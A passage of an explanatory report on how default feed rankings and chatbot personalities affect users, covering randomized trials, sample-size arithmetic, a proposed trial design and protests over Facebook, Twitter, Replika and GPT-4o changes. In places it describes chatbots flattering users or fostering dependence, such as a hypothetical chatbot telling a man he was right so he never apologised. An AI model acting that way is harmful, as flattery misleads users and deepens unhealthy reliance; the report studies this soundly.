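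The result supports the claim that taking ranking away from existing users for three months had little effect on their politics. People often cite it for a broader claim that it doesn't establish, that ranking has little effect on people's politics. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so a post could reach someone's newest-first feed because ranking had shown it to a friend who then shared it. A trial that changes the feeds of scattered individuals can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's.

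### Sixty-three changes during the trial

Meta altered the ranked feed while the trial was running, introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims about voter fraud. It has never published the dates and effects of many of these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for the changes' effect in a separate set of Facebook data. Starting on election day, 3 November, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%.

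Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the newest-first feed. Part of that gap may therefore come from the emergency changes. If the 24% drop applied on the last 51 of the trial's 91 days, the ranked feed's average share of untrustworthy content was 0.866 of its usual level, and the gap under the usual ranking would have been about 32% (because 0.591 ÷ 0.866 ≈ 0.68). This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. But even if the drop had applied throughout the trial, the usual ranking would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed.

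Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair caveat about applying their findings to another platform or year, but a weaker answer to Bagchi and colleagues, because readers couldn't tell from it that the comparison feed had changed partway through the study. It is harder to judge how that change affected the attitude results. The two feeds still showed people very different things, and attitudes didn't change, but Facebook's usual ranking might have made people more hostile than the temporary version did.

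The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which kept them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could in principle improve its feed while it knows researchers are studying it. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whose job was to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

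### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without the platform's help by paying people to stay on either X's ranked tab or its newest-first tab. They recruited American users through the survey company YouGov that July and randomly assigned each person a tab for about seven weeks, regardless of which one they had used before. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

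The design combined two experiments. In one, about half of the 1,206 people who had been using the newest-first tab switched the algorithm on. In the other, about half of the 3,759 people who had been using the ranked tab switched it off.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | up 0.14 standard deviations | down 0.06 (not significant) |
| Index of attitudes to policies and current news | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | no significant change |
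| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | up 5.5 percentage points | down 1.0 (not significant) |
| Had a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | down 7.4 percentage points | up 0.8 (not significant) |
| Followed at least one conservative account | up 3.7 percentage points | up 0.2 (not significant) |

The group that showed no effect was three times as large as the one that did, so having too few participants doesn't explain the difference. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported. The attitudes that changed were about that summer's news, on which opinions may be less fixed.

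The accounts people follow partly explain this. Compared with the newest-first tab, the ranked tab showed far fewer posts from news organisations (11% of posts instead of 27%), more from political activists (27% instead of 22%) and somewhat more conservative posts. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the trial, the newest-first tab would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts to people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked tab than to people who had never left newest-first. So switching the algorithm off would not have returned them to their old feed.

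The two groups had also chosen different tabs before the trial. The newest-first users were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who seek out a newest-first tab may differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as how much they like control. The shift also seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. On a platform with a different owner and different content, the shift could be in the opposite direction, or there might be none.

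### What a test on existing users can miss

Suppose Omar joined X in 2019, never changed a setting, and over four years followed a dozen activists he found through its ranked feed. A researcher then moves him to the newest-first tab for seven weeks. He still sees the activists' posts, and his opinions don't change. If everyone in the trial is like Omar, the researcher finds no effect, even if the default changed all of their opinions years ago.

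The arithmetic is simple:

total effect of the default = effect that disappears when it is switched off + effect that remains

A trial that switches a default off measures only the part of the default's effect that then disappears. If the default moved people by 0.12 standard deviations and 0.09 of that remains, the trial will find at most 0.03, and the default will look almost harmless. Participants in Guess and colleagues' Meta trial had also used ranked feeds before it began. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why the Meta trial found no political effects. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because their own trial also differed from the Meta trial in platform, year and political climate.

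The effects of a chatbot's personality can last after the company changes it, even though a chatbot has no list of followed accounts. Its memory may hold months of conversations from before the change, and memory can make a chatbot more agreeable. A user may have got into the habit of bringing it every quarrel with her husband. Someone who never apologised to his brother because a chatbot told him he was right won't necessarily apologise once the company makes it blunter. So if a company replaced a flattering default with a plain one and saw no change in its long-standing users after a month, the flattery could still have harmed them.

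### Changing what a ranked feed promotes

Switching from a ranked feed to a newest-first one changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, users who were switched saw less incivility but more untrustworthy content. Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed only one thing about it.

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged a person's X feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension treated a post with at least four of the eight as polarising. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

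The trial, published in *Science* in 2025, followed 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days to establish a baseline. For the next seven days, it pushed polarising posts far down some people's feeds and added such posts to other people's, while control groups kept their normal feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years' change in American attitudes. Neither group used X measurably more or less.

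The two-degree shift after a week was larger than what the Meta trial found in three months, probably because the extension removed 91% of the posts most likely to cause hostility, whereas a newest-first feed leaves many of them in. But Piccardi and colleagues questioned people the day after the trial, so the shift may have faded soon afterwards. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in small surveys inside the feed but not in the final questionnaire.

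In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial, lasting six months around the 2024 election. They used a browser extension to test five new ranking methods on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. One method moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, another also moved insults and outrage down, and a third added posts from 95 credible news sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the fifth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

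Taken together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party lower. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company that assumes its ranking already maximises the time people spend on its platform may be wrong, as X apparently was.

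Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly under the methods that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post on the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests two possible reasons: the researchers hadn't tested the methods on users beforehand, and news about the other side can be depressing even if it makes people less hostile. Facebook would probably have rejected a feed that people enjoyed less, so this result matters as much to a company as the polarisation result.

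The small average effect is probably real, because the researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance and three of them changed significantly. If the methods had done nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, three or more of the ten would pass the usual 5% test by chance only about 1% of the time. The trial can't show which method is best, because the one that added news and the one that demoted outrage scored 0.044 and 0.042, too close to separate. Stray and colleagues couldn't change people's feeds on their phones, so the effect might be larger if a platform adopted these methods everywhere.

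The network Bluesky lets anyone write a feed, so researchers can run an experiment there without the comparison feed changing in secret. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how the university's William Brady and his colleagues built three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one newest-first, and one that reduced the influence of people who post constantly or in toxic language. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to these feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

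After the election, people on the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than people on the newest-first feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They came to overestimate how much people in their network disliked the other party. Strangely, they also underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts, perhaps because such posts often start visible fights. They did not post, like or share differently, so a researcher who looked only at behavior would have missed the feed's effect on how they saw other people. People on the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than people on the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, which limits how far the results apply to other platforms.

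### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Chatbot trials lasting weeks have mostly studied loneliness and dependence rather than politics. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions: ordinary text, a voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also told people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups.

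By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people than at the beginning. Everyone used ChatGPT, so neither change is strong evidence of its effects. The researchers note that holidays or the time of year could have caused both. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The differences were at most 0.11 points on four- or five-point scales. The advantage disappeared among people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day.

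The finding that drew the most attention was that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes. Suppose a man's marriage breaks down in the second week. He is likely to become lonelier and to talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on his loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day wouldn't correct for this, because the trouble started later. To find out whether long conversations cause loneliness, researchers would have to assign conversation lengths at random.

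Comparing the two voices comes closest to testing personality, because their manners came from different system prompts. Outcomes were no worse on average with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, and people talked to it for about half a minute longer each day. Text differed from both voices in medium as well as manner, so comparing it with either voice can't show whether people reacted to the personality or to hearing it speak.

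*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that the researchers measured loneliness and social life at the start but did not measure dependence until the end of week one. If the engaging voice had made people attached to it within a few days, the analysis would have treated that attachment as their starting point. About half of the participants had also been using ChatGPT in text at least a few times a week before the trial, which is the same weakness as testing X's algorithm on people who already use it.

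*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids the problems with both the baseline and the comparison. The three-week study included a group that did not use AI and measured people's loneliness before they knew what their daily task would be.

How beneficial a chatbot appears can depend on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another trial, people who texted a chatbot every day gained less than people who texted a randomly chosen peer, though those peers had met briefly in person first, which may have helped. A company and a critic could each truthfully quote the result that suits them, because neither result shows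 whether people use the chatbot in place of YouTube or in place of time with a friend.

### A trial that varied the personality

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing so far to a trial of a default personality. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults each to one of five versions of the same openly available Llama model, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

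The five versions differed in how much the model acted like someone looking for a friend, by joking, expressing feelings, describing supposed experiences of its own, and showing interest in the person. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding more of the vector made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Users can't easily override the vector by asking for a different manner, as they can with an instruction in the system prompt. On the researchers' scale from −1 to +1, the typical model released in 2025 would score about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are already somewhat friendly.

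After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people coming to like the cold ones. A company that chose its default after testing a single conversation would have overestimated the appeal of warmth almost threefold. People never rated the warm versions more helpful.

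Attachment, measured each week by how sad participants felt when conversations ended, followed a different pattern. People with warm versions felt sadder, by 6 points on average, and the gap widened slightly over the month. Over the same period, they felt less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also studied in addiction. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of a routine. After four weeks, the researchers found no benefit to psychological or social health.

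Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm setting, and people liked the warmest version less. A company that tested only its coldest and warmest candidates could miss the setting with the largest effects, and current chatbots are close to that setting.

The A/B test OpenAI used to approve its GPT-4o update in April 2025 could not have shown any of these changes over weeks. Kirk and colleagues could detect them because they asked about enjoyment, usefulness and attachment separately and repeatedly. But their participants talked to the model as a daily task, and the researchers chose whether they discussed politics or personal matters. Someone who turns to a chatbot at two in the morning because nobody else is awake might become attached much faster.

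### How the chatbot trials compare with the feed trials

| Trial | Length | People | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | about 40,000 | Newest-first feeds with Meta's ranking, which changed during the trial |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | 4,965 | X's ranked and newest-first tabs, in both directions |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days | 1,256 | More or fewer polarising posts with X's normal feed |
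| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | 9,386 | Five new rankings with the platforms' own |
| Brady's team (Kellogg Insight) | 8 weeks | 2,000 | Two new rankings with a newest-first feed |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 | Text and two voices, with no group that avoided chatbots |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028, plus 1,506 | Five levels of warmth, and daily use with a single conversation |

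The chatbot trials are shorter than most of the feed trials but far longer than the persuasion experiments, most of which used a single conversation. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience suggesting that people take about three months to adjust to a change in a feed. If chatbots are similar, a four-week trial ends while people are still adjusting.

The feed trials also observed people using apps they would have opened anyway, whereas the chatbot trials told people to have a conversation every day. Assigning conversations makes the comparison between personalities cleaner, because everyone gets a similar dose. But a trial that asks for five to ten minutes can't show whether a personality would get people to talk for three hours a night, which is one of the main ways a default could do harm.

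Chatbot researchers can have more control over their experiments than feed researchers do. Kirk and colleagues ran their own copy of the model, so no company could alter it during the trial. Testing one person at a time also approximates a default's effect better for chatbots than for feeds, because a chatbot's replies to one user don't usually depend on which personality her friends' chatbots have, whereas her friends partly determine what she sees in a feed.

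### How many people a trial needs

Most of the effects in these trials are small, and a trial that is too small will usually miss them. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

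The effect is measured in standard deviations. A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% test, and adding 0.84 lets a real effect of the assumed size pass in 80% of trials instead of half. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 390 |
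| 0.12 (switching on X's algorithm) | about 1,090 |
| 0.06 | about 4,360 |
| 0.03 (roughly Stray and colleagues' result) | about 17,400 |

Measuring people before the trial reduces these numbers, because much of the difference between two people at the end was already there at the start. If r is the correlation between the two measurements, the trial needs only (1 − r²) times as many people. At r = 0.8, the 17,400 falls to about 6,300, and at r = 0.9 to about 3,300. This helps explain how Stray and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.027 with a control group of 2,729. They had surveyed people at the start, and they pooled all five methods and compared them with that one group.

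Gauthier and colleagues had only about 600 people in each of the groups used to measure the effect of switching the algorithm on, well short of 1,090. But they had a good deal of information about their participants beforehand, which gave them roughly the margin of error of a trial with 1,100 people per group and no such information. Someone planning a similar trial should still allow for an effect smaller than 0.12, because a trial that is only just large enough tends to reach statistical significance when chance has inflated its result.

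A small shift in an average can have a larger effect on the extremes. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations may therefore be worth testing with 34,800 participants, even though it would move the average person only from the middle of the population to just above the 51st percentile. Suppose emotional dependence follows a bell curve, and the most dependent 2% of users need help. If a new default moves everyone up by 0.12 standard deviations, that group grows to about 2.7%. For a chatbot with 10 million users, roughly 66,000 more people would need help.

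A large chatbot company could find 34,800 willing people in a day. A university paying each participant £20 would spend nearly £700,000 to recruit as many. Outside researchers will therefore mostly be limited to detecting effects of about 0.1 or more unless companies help them, and working with a company brings the difficulties that Guess and colleagues had with Meta.

### A trial for a default personality

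A company choosing between a warm default personality and a plain one should start with people who have never used its chatbot, inviting them to take part when they open an account. Before their first conversation, participants answer questions about loneliness, time spent with other people and how they handled their last serious disagreement. The company then randomly assigns them the warm or the plain personality. Both use the same underlying model, and the company changes neither version during the trial except for urgent safety repairs, which it records and publishes.

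People who open their first account in late 2026 will differ from those who did so in 2023, and many will have used a rival's chatbot. The company should ask new users about this and report results separately for those who have never used a chatbot. It could also run the same trial on existing users, as Gauthier and colleagues in effect did. If new users react to the warm default and existing users don't react to losing it, the company has reason to suspect that the default's effects persist after it is removed.

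The main phase should last six months, which is twice the adjustment period that Stray and colleagues cite. Participants use the chatbot as much or as little as they like. Those who type "be blunt with me" stay in their assigned group, because being able to ask for another manner is part of living with a default. People who stop using the chatbot also stay in their group. If a third of the warm version's users get bored and leave, and the company surveys only the rest, the results will overstate how content users are with that version. In Stray and colleagues' trial, the number of completed surveys fell from 16,823 at the start to 3,739 at the end, so the company should budget for survey reminders and for payments to people who have left.

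After six months, the company switches a random half of each group to the other personality and waits another two months before measuring everyone again. This produces four groups. Here is an invented set of results for dependence on the chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Months 1 to 6 | Months 7 and 8 | Dependence after month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Warm | 24 |
| Warm | Plain | 23 |
| Plain | Warm | 22 |
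| Plain | Plain | 20 |

People who had the warm personality throughout score 4 points higher than those who had the plain one throughout. If the company had tested only existing users of the warm version, it would have compared the top two rows, found a difference of 1 point and probably decided that the default hardly mattered. But people who lost the warm version still score 3 points higher than those who never had it. The third row shows that two months of warmth can raise dependence even in people who are used to a plain manner.

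A chatbot that remembers six months of warm conversations may not become entirely plain after the switch. Most participants should keep their chatbot's memories, because that is what would happen if the company changed its default. The company could offer to clear the memories for a few hundred participants chosen at random, to learn roughly how much of the lasting effect comes from the saved memories.

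To detect a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between any two of the four groups, the company needs about 1,090 people in each, or 4,360 in all. If a quarter drop out, it has to recruit about 5,800. Baseline surveys would reduce the number needed to study loneliness, but not dependence, because people can't depend on the chatbot before they've used it.

The company should name one main outcome in advance and publish the plan, so that it can't pick whichever of twenty measures looks best. It should also include at least one outcome that doesn't depend on the user's own opinion of the chatbot. For example, it could ask participants to nominate a friend or relative who is willing to answer a short survey about how the two of them are getting on, so that the results include cases like a brother who is still waiting for an apology.

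A trial like this deliberately gives some people a version that may turn out to be worse. Participants should know that their chatbot's manner may vary, even if the company doesn't tell them how. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent and monitored their participants' welfare throughout. In a longer trial, a company should also let an outside group stop the trial early if one version is clearly hurting people.

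ChatGPT's manner changes so often that neither personality may still be on offer when the results arrive after eight months. To deal with this, a company could recruit a new group of a few thousand consenting users every year and keep them on one fixed personality while everyone else gets the updates. Each new default would then have a comparison group that had never used it.

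## Changing the default and interpreting protest

Some users will protest almost any change to a default, and the company must then decide whether to wait, adjust the change or undo it. Social media companies mostly waited. The protests faded while use kept growing, and some executives concluded that users had been wrong about what they wanted. Waiting has worked less well for OpenAI, whose users were still protesting nearly eight months after it first removed GPT-4o.

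### Facebook's News Feed, 2006

Until September 2006, Facebook users found out what their friends were doing by visiting their profiles one at a time. The News Feed gathered this activity on the home page. Friends could already see all of it, but news of a break-up now reached them all at once. According to Kessler (2026), Facebook was under pressure to try something new because its internal data suggested that the site had stopped growing.

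Facebook switched the feed on late at night for about 10 million users. *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company* (Ingram, 2016) reports that roughly 10% of them threatened to leave or boycott the site. More than 745,000 people, about 7% of all users, joined one student's protest group within three days. Zuckerberg first told them to calm down and breathe. By that Friday he had written "We really messed this one up", as Time reported, and Facebook had added privacy controls. Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed* notes that Facebook gave users no way to turn the feed off.

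The threatened boycott had little effect. Membership rose every day that week, and engagement doubled, according to Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed*. The team had discussed shutting the feed down but kept it. Andrew Bosworth, one of the engineers, later said that the largest protest group "ironically served to prove that it was working", because no group could have grown that big before the feed existed. The group's growth did show that the feed spread information quickly, but people can use a tool to complain about it without wanting the tool.

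This protest eased after Facebook made a concession. Students had objected to losing control over who saw what, Facebook gave them some control, and Time reported that they felt their privacy had returned. A company that remembers only the growth figures will overlook that concession.

### Twitter and Instagram, 2016

Users protested against Twitter's ranked timeline before most of them had the feature, filling the site with the hashtag #RIPTwitter in response to a rumour. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, replied on 6 February that Twitter had "never planned to reorder timelines next week", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Twitter Introduces New Timeline That Places ‘Best’ Tweets First* (2016). Four days later Twitter introduced the ranked timeline as an option. It also said it would turn the feature on for everyone over the coming weeks, notify them and let them turn it off, according to B&T's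 *Surprise! Twitter Announces Changes To Its Timeline*.

The change was mild. Twitter put a selection of tweets at the top and left the rest below, newest first. Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* (2017) found a year later that the effects had been so subtle that casual users hardly noticed them. Twitter told investors that only about 2% of users had opted out and that people with the new timeline were tweeting, replying and liking more, which it called "a sign that it improves people's experience" (VentureBeat has the full statement). However, Fox Business' *1 Weird New Metric Twitter Investors Should Watch* pointed out that the off switch was several submenus deep in the settings.

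The Verge reported in March 2016 that Instagram users would not be able to opt out of the ranked feed once it left testing. More than 300,000 people, under 0.1% of Instagram's 400 million users, signed an online petition to keep the old order. Instagram said it was listening but finished the change by June. It kept gaining users, and it didn't offer a newest-first view again for six years.

### Instagram in 2022 and X in 2023

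In the summer of 2022, Instagram was testing a full-screen feed like TikTok's and showing people more posts from accounts they didn't follow. A photographer started a petition to "make Instagram Instagram again", and Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared its message with their hundreds of millions of followers. Mosseri defended the changes in a video. Two days later he ended the full-screen test and cut the number of recommended posts, though he said the number would rise again once the recommendations improved.

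Famous protesters must have helped, but Mosseri also said the usage figures for the new design weren't good. The company's own measurements supported the complaints, which made this protest much harder to dismiss than the one in 2016.

Twitter tried a home screen with separate ranked and newest-first tabs in March 2022 and dropped it within days after users complained. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and in January 2023 it introduced a similar design in which the app always opened on the ranked "For you" tab. This time the company kept it. Its one early concession was to make the website remember the user's last tab. Nobody seems to have published a count of the complaints or figures for how use changed. Both designs drew complaints, so the company's different responses probably had more to do with who was running it than with how many people objected.

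### Why continued use does not prove consent

During the #RIPTwitter protest, Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, gave the industry's usual reading of these episodes. He wrote that an algorithmic feed "was always the thing people said they didn't want" but that they showed they did by every metric. Ingram (2016) quotes him and disagrees in *Here’s What’s Wrong With Algorithmic Filtering on Twitter*.

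Taylor had a point. The #RIPTwitter protest was weak evidence about the ranked timeline, because it was a response to a rumour and most of the people who posted had never tried the feature. People are also often poor judges of how they will feel about something new. Hardly anyone today would want to go back to clicking through profiles one by one.

Continued use is weak evidence too. In 2006 a student who hated the News Feed could avoid it only by leaving Facebook, where all her friends were. Many later users didn't know there was anything to object to. Ingram cites a University of Illinois survey in which 60% of users were unaware that Facebook filtered their feeds. Growth can also hide departures. If 300,000 people leave a site in disgust and 800,000 who never saw the old version join, the company reports half a million more users. When a new feed gets more replies and likes, the company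 still has to find out whether users are happy with it, since engagement and satisfaction often differ.

Continued use is better evidence when leaving is easy. If a company shows both versions side by side, remembers each person's choice, and finds a month later that most protesters have switched to the new version on their own, it can reasonably conclude that they changed their minds. None of the companies ran that comparison.

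### Replika's change of February 2023

Many subscribers to the companion app Replika used it for erotic roleplay. In February 2023 Replika's owner, Luka, abruptly removed this function after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adults outside Italy. Their companions kept the same names and faces but now turned them down. *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard article (Boles, 2026), reports that some people experienced this as rejection by a partner. Others compared it to a death.

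The following month Luka restored the function for people who had joined before February and had lost it, but not for newer users, who had never had it. Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025.

A regulator was worried about children, so Luka had a serious reason to act and could hardly have given months of notice. But the company applied the change to everyone. If Luka had been able to check ages, a narrower change might have protected children without affecting adults.

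### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5, but many users had no warning that GPT-4o would disappear. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. About a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. He wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and thanked people for "the passion!"

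*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o in the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described losing a tool the user relied on; 6% of posts did both. One person had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called the sudden loss a huge blow to their creative business. Many also objected to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest language about this, such as "forced", 52% made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the first group is so small.

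OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer within about a week, but the protest continued. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, so people who had paid to keep GPT-4o weren't always talking to it. In November an OpenAI employee wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. A remark like that is likely to shift the dispute from the software to whether the company respects its users.

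On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, citing low use. Protest posts peaked around the retirement on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes thousands of messages about the model arriving during a live podcast with Altman, and users setting up their own copies through the API. OpenAI did not reverse the decision this time.

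The users' own copies were probably imperfect. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API on 17 February. The latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that many users were used to.

### Who protested and what they asked for

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. That is nearly ten posts per account, so counting posts makes the movement look larger than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that about 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o daily near the end. If each account belonged to a different one of those people, about one daily user in 16 protested on X, similar to the proportion of Facebook users who joined the student's group in 2006. The protesters were a tiny share of all ChatGPT users.

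GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sorted the posts into categories. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. (A post could have two reasons.) Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for the model back, and only 1% asked for compensation or other redress. So OpenAI could have met one of the most common demands without keeping GPT-4o.

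These percentages are rough. In a check on 200 posts, a human researcher and five models agreed only moderately about the reasons, and Wu hasn't yet checked the demands in the same way. The language of the posts also matters. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) covers 150 posts about the August change and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, but a company that read only English complaints could badly underestimate how many of its users felt bereaved.

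### Changes of tone that nobody announces in advance

Most changes to a chatbot's manner don't involve retiring a model. OpenAI changed the manner of ChatGPT's Instant models five times between January and May 2026, at intervals of 19, 21, 13 and 73 days. Someone who used ChatGPT on 21 January and came back on 17 March would have missed four of those changes. OpenAI described each change in its release notes at the time, usually in a sentence or two, and didn't offer the previous manner as an option. The January note did remind users that they could pick a different style in the settings.

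By contrast, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before removing o3. Users therefore get more warning when OpenAI retires a model than when it changes the manner of a model that keeps its name. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, so the next reply in an old conversation could differ in manner from the earlier ones.

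Small, frequent changes provoke less protest than one large one, and they are easier to correct. But a company shouldn't take the lack of protest as approval, because each change may be too small for users to notice. Some users do notice, and about 21% of the posts with demands in Wu's collection objected to changes in how a model behaved while it was still available.

### Grief after companion updates

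De Freitas, who also studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes, led a study of how people react when a chatbot's personality changes. His team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and the 30 days after the updates of February 2023 and August 2025. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, and Boles reports these figures:

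| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Negative posts rose nearly twice as much for Replika (25 points against 13), which fits its purpose as a companion. But 13 points is still a lot for a product that OpenAI sells as a general assistant.

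Luka removed one function without warning, while OpenAI replaced a whole model, with all its abilities, and removed other models at the same time. Some of the anger at OpenAI was therefore about worse answers or lost choices. The people posting may also have changed, since a crisis brings in users who had never felt a need to write. The words "can't cope" in a post are also not enough for a diagnosis. De Freitas says that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and he expects the average person to react less strongly. The study shows that some people grieve after an update, but it can't show what proportion of all users do.

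### Whether losing a personality is a different kind of loss

A person who loses a newest-first feed still has the same friends and posts, in a less convenient order. The company can fully restore the old feed, because sorting by time works the same way in 2026 as it did in 2016. Twitter more or less did this in 2018. But OpenAI can restore GPT-4o's manner only by running the old model. A "Friendly" preset on a new model may be just as kind and still be recognisably different.

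For people who use a chatbot as a tool, a change to its default personality differs from a change to a feed only in degree. Someone whose prompts for writing product descriptions stop working has a problem similar to that of a publisher who built a business around Facebook's old ranking. Both have to relearn something, and the publisher may well lose more money.

People who treat a chatbot as a companion seem to experience a different kind of loss. One sign is whether they would accept a substitute that worked equally well. Most of us would accept an identical replacement for a lost umbrella but not for a wedding ring. Lai found few posts by people planning to move their companion to another service, and suggests that users thought of the companion as inseparable from the particular model. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that how people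 cope depends partly on how human they believe the companion is and how final the ending seems.

This doesn't settle what the company owes them. An owner may close a café where a lonely customer spends every afternoon. The customer's grief is real, but most people would say the owner should give some warning, not that the café has to stay open forever. The comparison understates the responsibility of chatbot companies a little, because they also designed what the customer is attached to.

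### Sorting the complaints

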